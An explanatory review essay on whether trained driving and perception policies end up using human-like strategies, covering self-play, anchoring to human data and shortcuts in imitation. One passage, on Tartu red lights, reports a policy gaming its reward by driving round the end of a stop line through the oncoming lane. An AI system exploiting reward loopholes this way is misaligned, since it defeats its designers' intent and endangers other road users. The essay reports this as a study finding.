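Chapman's second rule was to keep the ball in a constant compass direction. Psychologists later added others, such as running so that the ball's path looks straight. *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies* (Belousov, Neumann and colleagues, 2016) tested whether a simulated fielder would follow these rules without being given them. The fielder's goal was to end up where the ball landed while using little energy and staying as certain as possible about the ball's position. It saw the ball less precisely at a distance or away from the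 centre of its gaze, and ran more slowly backwards than forwards. It repeatedly estimated the ball's position and speed, planned the best run and took only the first step of that plan.

When the ball flew 15 metres in three seconds and the fielder started about six metres from the landing point, the fielder's run satisfied all four of the rules that Belousov and colleagues checked. The tangent grew steadily and the compass direction stayed within five degrees. The rules held about as precisely as they do for human fielders, even when the researchers doubled all the distances.

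None of the four rules described the fielder's run when the ball was going overhead too fast to reach by running backwards. In these cases, the fielder turned away from the ball, sprinted, and looked back near the landing point, as good outfielders do. The rules did not fit even the last moments of the run, when the fielder was watching the ball again.

Belousov and colleagues then varied the ratio of the unpredictability of the ball's flight to the noise in the fielder's observations, and the ratio of reaction time to flight time. If the flight was predictable and the reaction time long, the best policy was to run straight to the landing point without looking at the ball. If the flight was unpredictable, the fielder did better to look back several times. When both ratios were large, the fielder missed the ball. An outfielder with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and three seconds to make the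 catch has time to keep watching, but the catcher behind home plate may have to rely on prediction. By the same logic, a computer that reacts faster than a person might do best with a different driving strategy, even on the same road.

These results support convergence in behaviour more than in perceptual variables. The simulated fielder always planned from estimated positions and speeds, not from the angles in the rules. The rules correctly described its path but not how it chose that path. Another fielder could follow the same path by watching an angle, without predicting anything.

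Höfer, Raisch and colleagues (2018), in *No free lunch in ball catching*, compared the two methods. Chapman's rule did better when air resistance, which the predictor's model omitted, bent the ball's path, while prediction from positions did better when the disturbances were random. In a two-dimensional version of the task, the researchers also used a learning algorithm to search for a policy that turned camera input directly into running. With regularisation, a technique that discourages needlessly complicated solutions, the algorithm found a policy equivalent to Chapman's rule. This is good evidence that training can discover a perceptual variable proposed for humans. But the task suited the rule, and the policy had only a camera, which can measure the ball's angle but not reliably its distance.

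Höfer and colleagues also prove that the current angle is not enough to predict the next one, so an agent that plans by simulating the future can't work from angles alone. Many driving policies plan several seconds ahead and may therefore need something like a map of positions, even if cameras are their only sensors.

### Collision detectors with two solutions

Fruit flies have more than 200 LPLC2 neurons, which help trigger the jump a fly makes to escape an approaching object. Each neuron has four branches, each receiving signals about motion in one direction. The branches are arranged so that the neuron responds to edges moving outward from the centre of its view. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Shallow neural networks trained to detect collisions*, investigated whether the task of detecting collisions is enough to produce this arrangement.

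Zhou and colleagues built a network of identical units, each covering a 60-degree cone of the visual field. Each unit received motion signals in four directions at points five degrees apart, and training set the weight given to the signals at each point. The simplest version had only 58 adjustable parameters. The network summed its units' responses to produce a probability of collision. The researchers trained it on 4,000 simulated trajectories, including spheres on a collision course, spheres that would miss, spheres moving away, and scenes that rotated around the fly. They gave it the correct answers but no recordings from real neurons.

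Training the single-unit version from 200 random starting points produced two working solutions with opposite structures. The outward solution, which matched the fly, responded to motion away from the centre of the unit's view, and the inward solution responded to motion towards it. In about 5 to 15% of runs, all the weights ended up close to zero and the network was useless.

The inward solution can detect an approaching object because the units look in fixed directions. When an object approaches the fly from one side of a unit's view, its leading edge enters at the rim and moves inward. There are many more directions off to the side than straight ahead, so a single inward unit detects more collisions than a single outward one. This advantage shrinks as the number of units grows, and above 32 units both types were almost perfect on the test.

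The outward solution also behaved like the real neurons: it responded similarly to expanding bars, and motion at the edge of its view suppressed it. Its response depended on the object's angular size, although its only inputs were motion signals. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this is partly because a larger outline activates more motion detectors, and partly because size and speed of expansion increase together as an object approaches. The network's response was therefore closer to eta than to tau. The training data may have contributed to this, because every approaching sphere had the same radius, so angular size was enough to determine distance.

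Small design changes affected which solution the networks learned. When Zhou and colleagues changed how the units processed inhibition, about half of the runs with one unit produced the outward solution, compared with almost 90% of those with 256 units. With another change to the units' response, networks of fewer than 32 units learned only the inward solution. The outward solution performed better when the background rotated during the approach, as it would for a turning fly, which suggests that a realistic task can favour the fly's solution. But Zhou and colleagues had copied much of the network's structure from the fly, so the network and the fly did not arrive at the same solution independently.

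A better-performing network is also not necessarily more like a brain. Layton and Steinmetz (2024), in *Accuracy optimized neural networks do not effectively model optic flow tuning*, trained networks to estimate an observer's movement and rotation from optic flow. They compared the networks' units with neurons in MSTd, a part of the monkey brain that responds to optic flow. An older model, which only compresses the flow into a few active components with no negative weights, was much less accurate when movement and rotation were combined, but its units resembled the neurons more closely than those of any network trained for accuracy. If the biological solution depends on constraints like those in the older model, training a driving policy to drive better will not necessarily lead to it.

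### A pedestrian with imperfect vision

Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024), in *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making*, gave a reinforcement-learning agent some human limitations and checked whether it then behaved like a person. The human data came from 20 people who stood at a virtual zebra crossing and pressed a button when they felt safe to cross. A car approached at 25 or 50 kilometres per hour, and in some trials it braked to a stop. The researchers wanted the model to reproduce four effects that earlier studies had also found:

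- People are more willing to cross when the car will take longer to arrive.
- For the same arrival time, they are more willing to cross in front of a faster car, which is further away.
- When a nearby car is giving way, they cross sooner if it is moving slowly.
- They also cross sooner if the car is stopping further from them.

The agent chose between going and waiting ten times a second. It gained 20 points for crossing safely and lost 20 for being hit, with a small penalty for delay. Wang and colleagues then added two assumptions, separately and together.

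Under the first, the agent had noisy vision. It judged the car's distance from its angle below the horizon, with a random error in the angle. For an eye height $h$ and a small angular error $\sigma$, the error in distance is roughly $d^2\sigma/h$, so doubling the distance quadruples the error. A statistical filter combined successive observations into an estimate of the car's position and speed, and the agent based its decision on that estimate.

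The second assumption was looming aversion, a dislike of crossing in front of something expanding quickly in view. Wang and colleagues subtracted $c/\tau$ from the reward for crossing, where $c$ is the strength of the dislike. The penalty for crossing with two seconds to spare was therefore twice the penalty for crossing with four.

| Assumptions | Effects reproduced | Average error in crossing time |
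|---|---|---|
| Neither | None | 2.90 s |
| Looming aversion only | Arrival time and stopping distance; partly the speed of a yielding car | 0.94 s |
| Noisy vision only | Arrival time and the preference for faster cars; partly the speed of a yielding car | 1.30 s |
| Both | All four | 0.34 s |

With perfect vision and no aversion, the agent crossed immediately whenever it was physically safe. With noisy vision, it learned to prefer crossing in front of faster cars, which was the best policy for its eyesight. Psychologists had described the same preference in people as a bias. This supports conditional convergence, in which a policy becomes more human-like if it shares human limitations and preferences.

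Wang and colleagues wrote tau into the reward, so the agent did not discover it. They also gave the agent estimates of position and speed instead of an image, and fitted the noise and aversion settings to the same trials they used to judge the model. But that flexibility was limited, because a single pair of settings for all 20 people gave an average error of 0.36 seconds, almost as good as fitting each person separately.

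The model also shows that even a simple learned policy can be hard to interpret. It has few inputs and only two possible actions, and Wang and colleagues designed the reward and the vision themselves. Yet they can't fully explain why noisy vision makes the agent prefer faster cars. They suspect that the agent's estimates of arrival time vary more for slower cars.

### Reasons to expect different strategies

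A car with lidar and radar is closer to the agent with perfect vision than to a person. It might not use time to contact, since it can calculate the deceleration needed to stop, $v^2/2Z$, from direct measurements of closing speed $v$ and distance $Z$. Its errors also differ from a person's, because the laser's error does not grow with the square of the distance. If noisy vision causes some of people's habits, a policy without that noise is less likely to learn them.

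Different strategies can also earn the same reward, as the two collision detectors show, and nothing in training then favours the human one. The car's behaviour may not reveal which strategy it learned. In *Autonomous Braking System via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a simulated car learned to stop for a pedestrian. In one example it began to brake about 20 metres away, gently at first and then hard, and stopped about five metres short. Under Lee's equation, this pattern is typical of a driver who lets tau fall too quickly and then has to brake harder to compensate. A controller that braked harder as the distance shrank would produce a similar pattern.

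Machines also have different bodies and incentives from people. *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a drone that learned to catch another drone in a net. It learned to turn the net towards its target, although the reward did not specifically require this, and a person with a net would probably do the same. But the drone's net worked from both sides, so it also learned to catch targets behind it without turning round. Cars with cameras on every side have a similar advantage, since they don't have to look away from the road to check a mirror. A driving policy also has no equivalent of human unease about a fast-approaching object unless its designers add a penalty for it to the reward or the policy picks up the habit from human examples.

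### What information does the network pick up?

Some psychologists in Gibson's tradition think researchers should start with the information available in the task before trying to explain what each part of a network does. In *Black Boxes and Theory Deserts*, Faries and Raja argue that networks seem impossible to understand partly because researchers lack a theory of what to look for. An image can vary in colour, lighting, shape and many other ways, but most of these make no difference to when an approaching object will arrive. Ecological psychology, the school Gibson founded, holds that perception detects the few patterns that stay informative while everything else changes. Faries and Raja give tau as an example of such a pattern for an approaching object.

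Faries and Raja propose training networks on data that contains the relevant pattern, then checking whether the network's overall activity rises and falls with it. Neuroscientists have reported such a match between tau and human brain activity. Faries and Raja also recommend disturbing the network or feeding it specially designed inputs to see how it responds. They confine the argument to networks that serve as models of the brain, and say that experiments will have to show whether it succeeds.

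Faries and Raja's argument is weakest where it moves from tau being present in the data to the network detecting it. They argue from theory that if perception consists of detecting such information, and the network is a model of perception, then the network must be detecting tau. But a video of an approaching car also contains the car's size, its rate of expansion and its brake lights, and training will lead the network to use whatever reduces the error. Zhou and colleagues' network is a counterexample, because tau was available in its training data but the outward solution tracked angular size.

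A companion paper, *Debt-free intelligence* by Davies-Barton, Raja and colleagues, better explains how a network comes to rely on one pattern and not another. It discusses autoencoders, networks that squeeze their input through a narrow middle layer and then reconstruct it. To do this they have to exploit regularities in the data, which nobody needs to specify in advance. Davies-Barton and colleagues see this as the network adapting to its surroundings without having to represent any beliefs about them. They quote the psychologist William Warren's example of a water beetle larva whose prey floats on the surface of a pond. Light usually comes from above, so the larva can find food with a simple circuit that makes it swim towards light, without knowing where light comes from. If this is right, one can find out what a system relies on by breaking the regularity, for instance by lighting the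 pond from below.

### A test with conflicting cues

The same idea gives a test for a driving policy. In ordinary traffic, a nearby car also tends to look large, expand quickly and have a short time to contact, so a policy could brake at a sensible moment using any of these cues. A cue-conflict test sets up encounters in which the cues call for braking at different moments, and the moment the policy brakes shows which cue it follows.

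Suppose a policy approaches a stationary car 1.8 metres wide at 20 metres per second and starts to brake 40 metres away. At that point tau is two seconds and the car's image is growing at 0.0225 radians per second. The testers then replace the car with a motorcycle 0.8 metres wide. At 40 metres tau is still two seconds, but the image is growing at 0.010 radians per second. A controller that brakes when the image grows at 0.0225 radians per second will not brake until the motorcycle is about 27 metres away, 1.3 seconds from contact.

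This pair can't separate tau from distance, because both are the same for the two vehicles. To separate them, the testers compare the original approach to the car with one at 10 metres per second, where tau reaches two seconds at 20 metres instead of 40. The table shows where five simple controllers would start to brake if all of them brake at 40 metres in the original approach.

| The controller brakes when | Motorcycle at 20 m/s | Car at 10 m/s |
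|---|---|---|
| Tau falls to 2 s | 40 m | 20 m |
| Distance falls to 40 m | 40 m | 40 m |
| Expansion reaches 0.0225 rad/s | 27 m | 28 m |
| Angular size reaches 0.045 rad | 18 m | 40 m |
| Stopping requires 5 m/s² | 40 m | 10 m |

Every row is different, so two extra approaches are enough to distinguish these five controllers. Testers need only the policy's inputs and outputs.

They would still not know whether a policy in the first row had calculated tau from the image or by dividing a measured distance by a speed. A simulator can distinguish the two by making the car ahead grow. If the car's width grows by 10% per second, its image expands faster than it would from the approach alone, and the tau calculated from the image falls to two seconds at 50 metres. A controller that uses the image will brake there, while one that uses the laser's distance and the closing speed will brake at 40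 metres.

Real policies will not fit the table neatly. A policy may recognise a motorcycle and leave more room for it, however its image is changing, so the testers should also try cars scaled down to the width of a motorcycle. A policy may react oddly to a swelling car or other strange objects, because nothing like them appeared in training. It may also combine several cues, or switch between them as the gap closes. To find out how much each cue contributes, the testers would need to vary width and speed in many small steps.

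They would also need to test human drivers on the same approaches. People don't match the tau row exactly either. They judge that small vehicles will arrive later than large ones, and the pedestrians in Wang and colleagues' data were more willing to cross in front of a faster car with the same time to contact. A policy that followed tau exactly might therefore be less human-like than one that braked late for motorcycles.

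## How policies drive when trained without human data

Self-play is the clearest test of whether the driving task itself makes a policy's behaviour more human-like, provided the designers have not built that behaviour into the reward or the simulator.

### GIGAFLOW

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known experiment of this kind. Apple's simulator GIGAFLOW ran 38,400 small worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users, and a single network controlled every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian. In under ten days on one computer with eight processors, the simulated road users covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving.

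The network receives the car's speed, its distance from the centre of the lane, its angle to the lane and the curvature of the road. It also receives the position, size, heading and velocity of up to 20 nearby road users, as well as points along the lanes and road edges, but no images. At each step it picks one of 12 ways to change the car's acceleration.

Each road user had its own randomly chosen reward weights, so some drove cautiously, others ran red lights and a few drove against the traffic. The network was given the weights of the road user it was controlling but not anyone else's, so it had to allow for bad drivers. To reinforce this, the designers made as many as 5% of road users occasionally blind to other vehicles and had as many as 10% brake sharply for no reason.

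No one scripted the cars' manoeuvres, but as training went on they learned to take turns merging where lanes closed, to clear gridlock, and to turn round in several moves when an obstacle blocked the road. After about 90 million kilometres of practice, cars from every lane could merge reliably when an accident closed all but one lane of a highway.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested the policy, without further training, on three benchmarks where other software controlled the traffic. It beat policies that other teams had designed or trained specifically for each benchmark. On Waymax, which uses 44,097 scenes from real recordings, it had 187 collisions, and the team judged only five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. In a separate long run, it averaged 3 million kilometres between incidents. American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, but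 the comparison favours the policy because every other road user in that run was a copy of it with the same cautious settings.

GIGAFLOW's score for human-likeness was less impressive. The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge takes recorded traffic scenes, has a policy continue each one many times for eight seconds, and uses these simulations to estimate how probable the real movements were. It combines speed, acceleration, distance to other road users, collisions and other features in one realism score. GIGAFLOW scored 0.62, compared with 0.72 for a replay of the human drivers and 0.66 for the best imitation model in the comparison. A policy that leaves everyone standing still scores 0.50, so GIGAFLOW closed only about half the gap between that baseline and the human replay. It did well on collisions (0.95) and badly on speed (0.26, compared with 0.56 for the human replay).

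### Human preferences in the reward

GIGAFLOW's driving looks natural, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues describe its reward as minimalistic. But the reward has nine terms, and only three of them describe the bare task of reaching a destination without hitting anything or leaving the road. The other six are:

- a penalty for accelerating, braking or cornering at more than 3 m/s², or for changing acceleration too abruptly
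- a reward for staying near the lane's centre, parallel to it and facing the right way
- a reward for moving forward at more than 2.5 metres per second
- a penalty for reversing
- a penalty for crossing a stop line at a red light
- a small penalty for every moment that passes, except when the car is standing still.

A car's driving looks human when it keeps to its lane, brakes gently, seldom reverses and waits at red lights, but the designers specified all of these behaviors. The comfort limits, for instance, exist for the passengers, since the network doesn't need a smooth ride.

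Even the policy's waiting at red lights is partly a result of how the designers set up training. Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, and GIGAFLOW discounts them by 0.1% for every 0.3 seconds. A one-minute wait at a red light would therefore reduce the value of all later rewards by 18%, compared with 3% for a ten-second wait. The designers capped red lights at ten seconds during training so that the policy would not gain by running them. The policy still waited at longer lights in the benchmarks.

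The merging is better evidence of convergence, because the reward has no term for it. The same is true of how the policy changes lanes to escape a car cutting in, or circles the block when traffic prevents a three-point turn. These are sensible solutions that a person might also find, but any competent driver would use them, so they are weak evidence that the policy shares people's finer habits, such as how fast they like to go or how much room they leave.

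### Self-play with a minimal reward

In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) removed the extra reward terms. Their policy gained one point for reaching its destination and lost one for colliding or leaving the road, with no other rewards or penalties. It trained for 20 billion steps, about 63 years of driving, on nine-second traffic scenes from Waymo's recordings. As in GIGAFLOW, its inputs were the positions, sizes and speeds of nearby objects.

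The researchers then put the policy in control of one car in each of 10,000 new scenes, while all other road users repeated their recorded movements. The policy reached its destination without mishap 97% of the time, but it caused a collision in 2.1% of the scenes. A collision counts as the policy's fault if its car was moving towards a vehicle in front of it. The policy also drove aggressively, squeezing through narrow gaps and swerving round other cars.

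The policy always rushed to finish because the reward lost 1% of its value every tenth of a second. It took 3.8 seconds on average, which made its one point worth 0.68. At 6.4 seconds, the average for a more human-like version, the point would have been worth 0.53. Cornelisse and colleagues remark that people want to arrive on time, which is not the same as arriving as soon as possible.

They also compared the policy's choices with those of a network trained to imitate human drivers. The difference grew throughout training, even as the policy became better at reaching its goals. This is the most direct evidence against convergence in any of the self-play studies, though the task was greatly simplified. The simulator limited acceleration to 8 m/s² but did not penalize harsh driving below that limit. If training had included penalties for the discomfort, effort or worry that people feel, the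 policy's choices might have become more like the imitation network's.

### Anchoring the policy to human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues corrected much of this with very little human data. They trained a small network, the anchor, to imitate 30 minutes of driving, made up of 200 nine-second clips. Then they repeated the self-play from scratch with an added penalty for departing from the anchor:

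$$\lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{o}\!\left[\sum_a h(a \mid o)\,\log\frac{h(a \mid o)}{\pi(a \mid o)}\right].$$

Here $h(a \mid o)$ is the probability that the anchor would choose action $a$ in situation $o$, $\pi(a \mid o)$ is the probability that the policy would, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty (0.075 in this study). The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. It is zero if the policy and the anchor give each action the same probability as each other. The average covers situations the policy itself gets into, including many that never came up in the 30 minutes of recordings.

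The divergence depends on the order of $h$ and $\pi$. Suppose at some junction the anchor waits 60% of the time, creeps forward 39% and cuts in 1%. The table gives the divergence for two imaginary policies, first in Cornelisse and colleagues' order and then with the two swapped.

| | Waits | Creeps forward | Cuts in | Divergence | Divergence, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 60% | 39% | 1% | 0 | 0 |
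| Timid policy | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.13 | 0.44 |
| Pushy policy | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.18 | 0.43 |

In the first order, the penalty is mainly for giving up something people often do. The pushy policy is penalized only lightly, even though it cuts in 20 times as often as the anchor, so cutting in has to be discouraged mainly by the collision penalty. In the swapped order, the two policies are penalized about equally.

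The anchored policy caused fewer collisions than either the unanchored one or SMART, an imitation model that learned from the full Waymo dataset:

| | Self-play alone | Self-play with a 30-minute anchor | Imitation (SMART) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions it caused | 2.1% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| All collisions | 2.7% | 2.0% | 4.4% |
| Left the road | 0.6% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| Realism score | 0.680 | 0.725 | 0.755 |

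Three hours of human driving data reduced the at-fault collision rate to 0.6%, and 30 hours did not reduce it further. With only ten minutes, the rate was 1.4%, and total collisions were higher than with no anchor.

The anchored policy's pace changed most. It took 6.4 seconds to finish instead of 3.8. Its average error relative to the human driver fell from 13.3 metres to 5.6 along the direction of travel, and from 2.4 metres to 1.3 sideways. It also kept longer following distances and gave way more at junctions.

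The anchored policy's remaining crashes were also less severe. Cornelisse and colleagues estimated how much each crash would change the car's speed, which is a good predictor of injury. The change exceeded 15 miles per hour in 23.3% of the crashes the unanchored policy caused, but in 2.0% of those the anchored policy caused. The largest change fell from 14.8 metres per second to 7.4. They also report that the average fell from 2.10 metres per second to 1.78, but their breakdown by severity implies an average of at least 2.4 for the unanchored policy, so the breakdown and the 2.10 figure can't both be right.

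The gain in safety is smaller than the headline figure suggests. Subtracting the first row of the table from the second gives the rate of collisions that were not the policy's fault, which rose from 0.6% to 1.3%. A slower car probably spends more time in the way of recorded cars, which can't brake for it. The anchored policy also left the road more often. As a result, the proportion of trips without any mishap rose only from 96.7% to 96.8%.

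Still, the experiment separates skill from style fairly well. The 30-minute anchor alone completed only 37% of its trips without mishap, so the policy must have learned most of its skill from self-play. The human data mainly determined which of many workable styles the policy adopted. That style came from a particular group of people, since the clips show Waymo's own expert drivers.

### Other anchors, and another city

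*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) had already used a much larger anchor, trained on the full Waymo dataset and with access to the whole scene, and measured the divergence in the opposite direction. Its policy's realism rose from 0.710 to 0.741, still below the best imitation model's 0.766. Even an anchor with a realism score of only 0.64 produced a policy that scored 0.73. Scores from different studies aren't comparable because the set-ups differ.

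Chang and colleagues also tried rewarding actions to which the anchor assigned high probability, but this didn't help. They think this is because human drivers often have several reasonable options, and a policy trained to choose the most likely action learns only one of them. The divergence preserves the variety by matching the whole distribution.

The best evidence for convergence comes from moving a policy between cities. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested a policy that imitated Boston drivers on scenes from Singapore, where people drive on the left. The policy reached its destination only 42% of the time. It was then trained by self-play on Singapore's map, anchored to the original Boston policy, rewarded for reaching the goal, and penalized for collisions and leaving the road. Its success rate rose to over 90%.

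Wang and colleagues measured realism against drivers in Singapore, and it rose from 0.679 to about 0.765. The policy became more like the local drivers without training on their driving, so road layout and the need to avoid other cars must account for part of how people drive there. Some of the gain came from failing less often, because a policy that keeps failing on unfamiliar roads will score badly for realism whatever its style. The policy also kept much of what it had learned from people in Boston.

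### Human-like and human-compatible

In Cornelisse and colleagues' results, SMART had the highest realism score, but around people it caused more than twice as many collisions as the anchored policy. An imitation model can closely match human drivers' speeds and distances for most of a trip and still cause a collision.

Part of the problem is that the realism score measures similarity to what one driver did. Chang and colleagues give the example of a recorded driver who turned into a car park. Their policy carried straight on and stayed on the road, which was good driving, but it got a low score for its use of the map. Similarly, if faulty sensor data makes a recorded car appear to hit something, a policy scores higher for hitting it too.

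Human-compatible driving is harder to measure, because the test should include people. These experiments replay recordings of human drivers, who can't respond to the policy by slowing down, sounding the horn or refusing to let it into a gap. The alternative is to control the other cars with the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple formula that adjusts a car's speed to the gap in front, but these cars don't react much like people do.

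Counting only at-fault collisions also misses crashes in which a policy brakes where no person would and gets hit from behind, because the policy isn't at fault under Cornelisse and colleagues' definition. Yet being predictable to the driver behind is a large part of being human-compatible. Other drivers predict what a car will do partly by assuming that it will behave like a human driver, so being human-compatible depends partly on being human-like.

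The anchored policy's advantage over imitation also depends on the scene. In the 200 scenes where the car's path most often crossed those of other road users, the best anchored policies caused collisions 2.1 to 2.8% of the time, about the same as the imitation policy SMART at 2.7%. Self-play without an anchor did worse, at 4.9%.

*TerraZero* (2026) argues that earlier work on anchoring ties the policy to recorded driving and prevents it from exploring anything better. This objection is fair if the aim is the best possible driver, but less convincing if the car has to share the road with people now, because a manoeuvre that works well among copies of the policy may confuse human road users.

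### Which traffic rules emerge

Some of what drivers do follows from the shape of the road, and some is pure convention. For example, it is a convention that a car on a side road waits for one on the main road. The two drivers would avoid a collision equally well if the main-road driver always waited, as long as both expected it.

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) looked for such rules one at a time. They trained policies much as Apple did, but on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to put one on the road. They then set up scenes on the map and watched the better-behaved of their two networks drive.

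**Turning lanes.** In 128 scenes the car had to turn but started in the wrong lane. It changed lanes before turning in all but one. The reward has no term for turning lanes, but the task probably favours turning from the correct lane, because the route markers follow a map of the legal connections between lanes and turning from the wrong lane can mean cutting across another car. Oddly, the policy usually changed lanes early and gradually for right turns, but for left turns it waited until one to three seconds before the turn.

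**Giving way.** In 63 scenes, one car approached on a main road and another on a side road with a give-way line. The cars never collided, but the car on the main road gave way 59% of the time, even though it had priority. When Sisask and colleagues hid the lines from the policy, the outcome changed in only one scene, so the cars were evidently settling who went first by some other means. This works because the same network drives both cars. A human driver on the main road would expect to go first and might not slow down.

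**Crosswalks.** The policy stopped in 39% of 64 scenes with a pedestrian waiting at the kerb. When the pedestrian was already crossing, it stopped in 14%, drove across in front of them in 15%, and passed behind them in 71%. Sisask and colleagues count passing behind as giving way, so by their definition the policy gave way in 85%. The policy seems to have learned not to hit pedestrians, which the collision penalty would encourage, but not that they have priority.

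**Red lights.** The reward included a penalty for crossing a red stop line. The simulator drew that line only across the lane entering the junction, and the policy learned to avoid the penalty by pulling into the oncoming lane and driving round the end of the line. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that the researchers inspected in a separate benchmark. Most of the others occurred because the benchmark, unlike the training reward, penalised cars that had already crossed the line when the light changed but had not yet fully entered the junction.

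The policy had no incentive to stop at stop signs, and in the same benchmark it often didn't. In 62% of the 117 violations, there was nobody it needed to give way to. In another 24%, it stopped for another vehicle but in the wrong place, and in the remaining 14% it drove on and created a dangerous situation. People also roll through stop signs at empty junctions, so the first group of violations is not especially inhuman.

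These policies were much weaker than Apple's GIGAFLOW policy. On one set of benchmark routes, the network in these tests scored 29 out of 100, while GIGAFLOW scored 93. The network also had about a tenth as many parameters. GIGAFLOW hardly ever ran red lights. Sisask and colleagues believe its penalty for doing so was very similar to theirs, and they can't explain the difference. More training might remove some of the failures, but it is hard to see how it would teach the policy who has priority at a side road, because nothing in the reward depends on that. Sisask and colleagues also didn't put human drivers through the same scenes, so the tests compare the policy with the traffic code, not with how people in Tartu drive.

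### A racing agent that brakes like a professional

A car alone on a race track has no conventions to learn, and everyone agrees on its goal. Bári and Palkovics (2025), in *Vision based driving agent for race car simulation environments*, trained a network to drive a simulated racing car as fast as possible around one circuit. They used ordinary reinforcement learning rather than self-play, since there were no other cars, but this training too used no human driving. The network's only input was the image of the track. At every step it received a reward for its progress along the centre line, with extra terms for events such as finishing the lap or leaving the track.

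The policy first completed a lap after about 10 million training steps and matched a professional's lap times after about a billion. By then it was taking corners as racing drivers do, approaching along the outside edge, cutting to the inside at the slowest point and moving back out under full throttle. On the straights it stayed at full throttle until the last moment, then braked as hard as it could without locking the wheels. Race engineers and professional drivers could not tell its throttle and brake traces from a person's.

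The network's steering trace was noticeably different. Bári and Palkovics attribute this to the simulated steering wheel, which took no effort to turn and could move at any speed. The network also made 20 decisions a second, about twice the rate they give for a professional driver.

The network therefore resembles human drivers only where both face the same problem. Full throttle followed by maximum braking is a common solution to minimum-time problems, so a person and a network would plausibly both arrive at it when minimizing lap time. But human steering also depends on how the driver's arms move, a constraint the network does not have. The comparison rests on expert opinion rather than measurement and covers only one circuit, but it is consistent with the results from Tartu and Singapore.

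The braking also shows that a network can get more from an image than its designers might expect. Antilock brakes normally rely on wheel-speed sensors. This network had none, but it eased off the brake whenever the wheels were about to lock. Bári and Palkovics suggest that it detected the loss of steering, because a locked tyre can't push the car sideways, but they did not test what in the image it was responding to. The racing line passes close to the inside edge of each bend, but this doesn't show that the network was using the tangent point.

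### Positions instead of images

Apart from the racing agent, all these policies received lists of objects as input. GIGAFLOW's network gets the curvature of the road as a number, so it doesn't need the tangent point. It also gets the position and velocity of the car ahead, so it doesn't need to judge its approach from how that car's image grows. Its behaviour can show which conventions and driving style emerge from training, but not whether a network with a camera would discover the visual cues that people use.

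Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined what their networks respond to. Alongside the policy, they trained a second network to estimate how much reward a car can expect from its current situation. They mapped its estimates for a car placed at every point on the road near another vehicle moving at 36 kilometres per hour. When the car was stationary, the danger zone was in front of the other vehicle. When the car was going faster than the other vehicle, the danger zone was behind that vehicle. The network's estimate of danger therefore depends on both distance and closing speed. Time to contact and the deceleration needed to avoid a crash also depend on these two quantities, and the maps don't show which of those measures the network's estimates match more closely. A cue-conflict test could distinguish between them, but neither would be a visual cue.

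They also removed the surrounding road users one at a time and measured how much the outputs changed. A car speeding towards a queue at a red light lowered the estimate of future reward, but it might not change the policy's action if no action would help. This test identifies which road users affect the outputs, but not which of their properties the policy uses.

Self-play is restricted to object lists mainly because it needs billions of steps, and drawing a realistic image for each one is slow. Two projects from the summer of 2026 avoid this problem by using simpler images. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trains policies from images in a fast simulator, using a method based on DAgger, in which the learner drives and an expert supplies the correct action for each situation the learner gets into. How the policy drives therefore depends on the expert, but it has to learn for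 itself how to work out the correct action from the image.

*Pictura* (2026) reduces each scene to boxes, lanes and lines, drawn in perspective from the driver's position, and leaves out colour, texture and other details of appearance. A box still grows as the car approaches it, so a policy trained on these pictures could learn to use tau, angular size or the rate of expansion. Such a policy would be well suited to the test with the car and the motorcycle, because the pictures contain few other cues that could explain when it brakes.

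## Shortcuts in policies trained on human driving

Every example in imitation learning comes from a driver who had a reason for acting, but training takes no account of that reason, so a policy may copy human behaviour without learning human strategies. When a driver brakes for a pedestrian, many other things in the recording also coincide with the braking. A policy suffers from causal confusion when it relies on something that merely accompanies the expert's action rather than on its cause. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut.

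### How an effect replaces a cause

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. Two networks learn from the same recordings of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. One network gets images of the road and the dashboard, and the other gets images of the road only. Both fit the recordings well, but the first drives badly because it has learned to brake when the light is on.

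A hypothetical example shows why training would lead a policy to copy the light. Suppose the recording has ten images a second, and the driver brakes once a minute for three seconds. The light in each image shows whether the driver was braking a tenth of a second earlier. A policy that copies the light is therefore wrong in only two of the minute's 600 images, when the driver first presses the pedal and when the driver lets go, and is right 99.7% of the time. A policy that looks for pedestrians has the right reason for braking, but if it misjudges one image in a hundred, it makes six mistakes a minute, three times as many.

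When the policy takes over the car, the light is off, so the policy doesn't brake and the light stays off. In the recordings, the light came on when pedestrians were present because the human driver braked for them, but now it comes on only if the policy brakes.

The car's speed can mislead a policy in the same way. A slowing car usually keeps slowing for another moment, and a stopped car usually stays stopped. A policy that learns the second pattern may fail to set off again after stopping. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) identified this failure in realistic simulated traffic and called it the inertia problem. The same study warned that adding data can make a policy worse, because most real driving consists of a few simple behaviours and the variety of the recordings grows too slowly.

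### Repeating the last action

De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on five simple tasks, including playing the video game Pong, driving a car up a hill, and making a robot hop. They trained two sets of networks with the same design on the same demonstrations, but gave one set the expert's previous action as an extra input. In the video games, this input was a small number in the corner of the screen. Both sets predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on demonstrations they had not seen. When the networks performed the tasks themselves, those with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the network with the extra input predicted the expert's actions more accurately but played worse.

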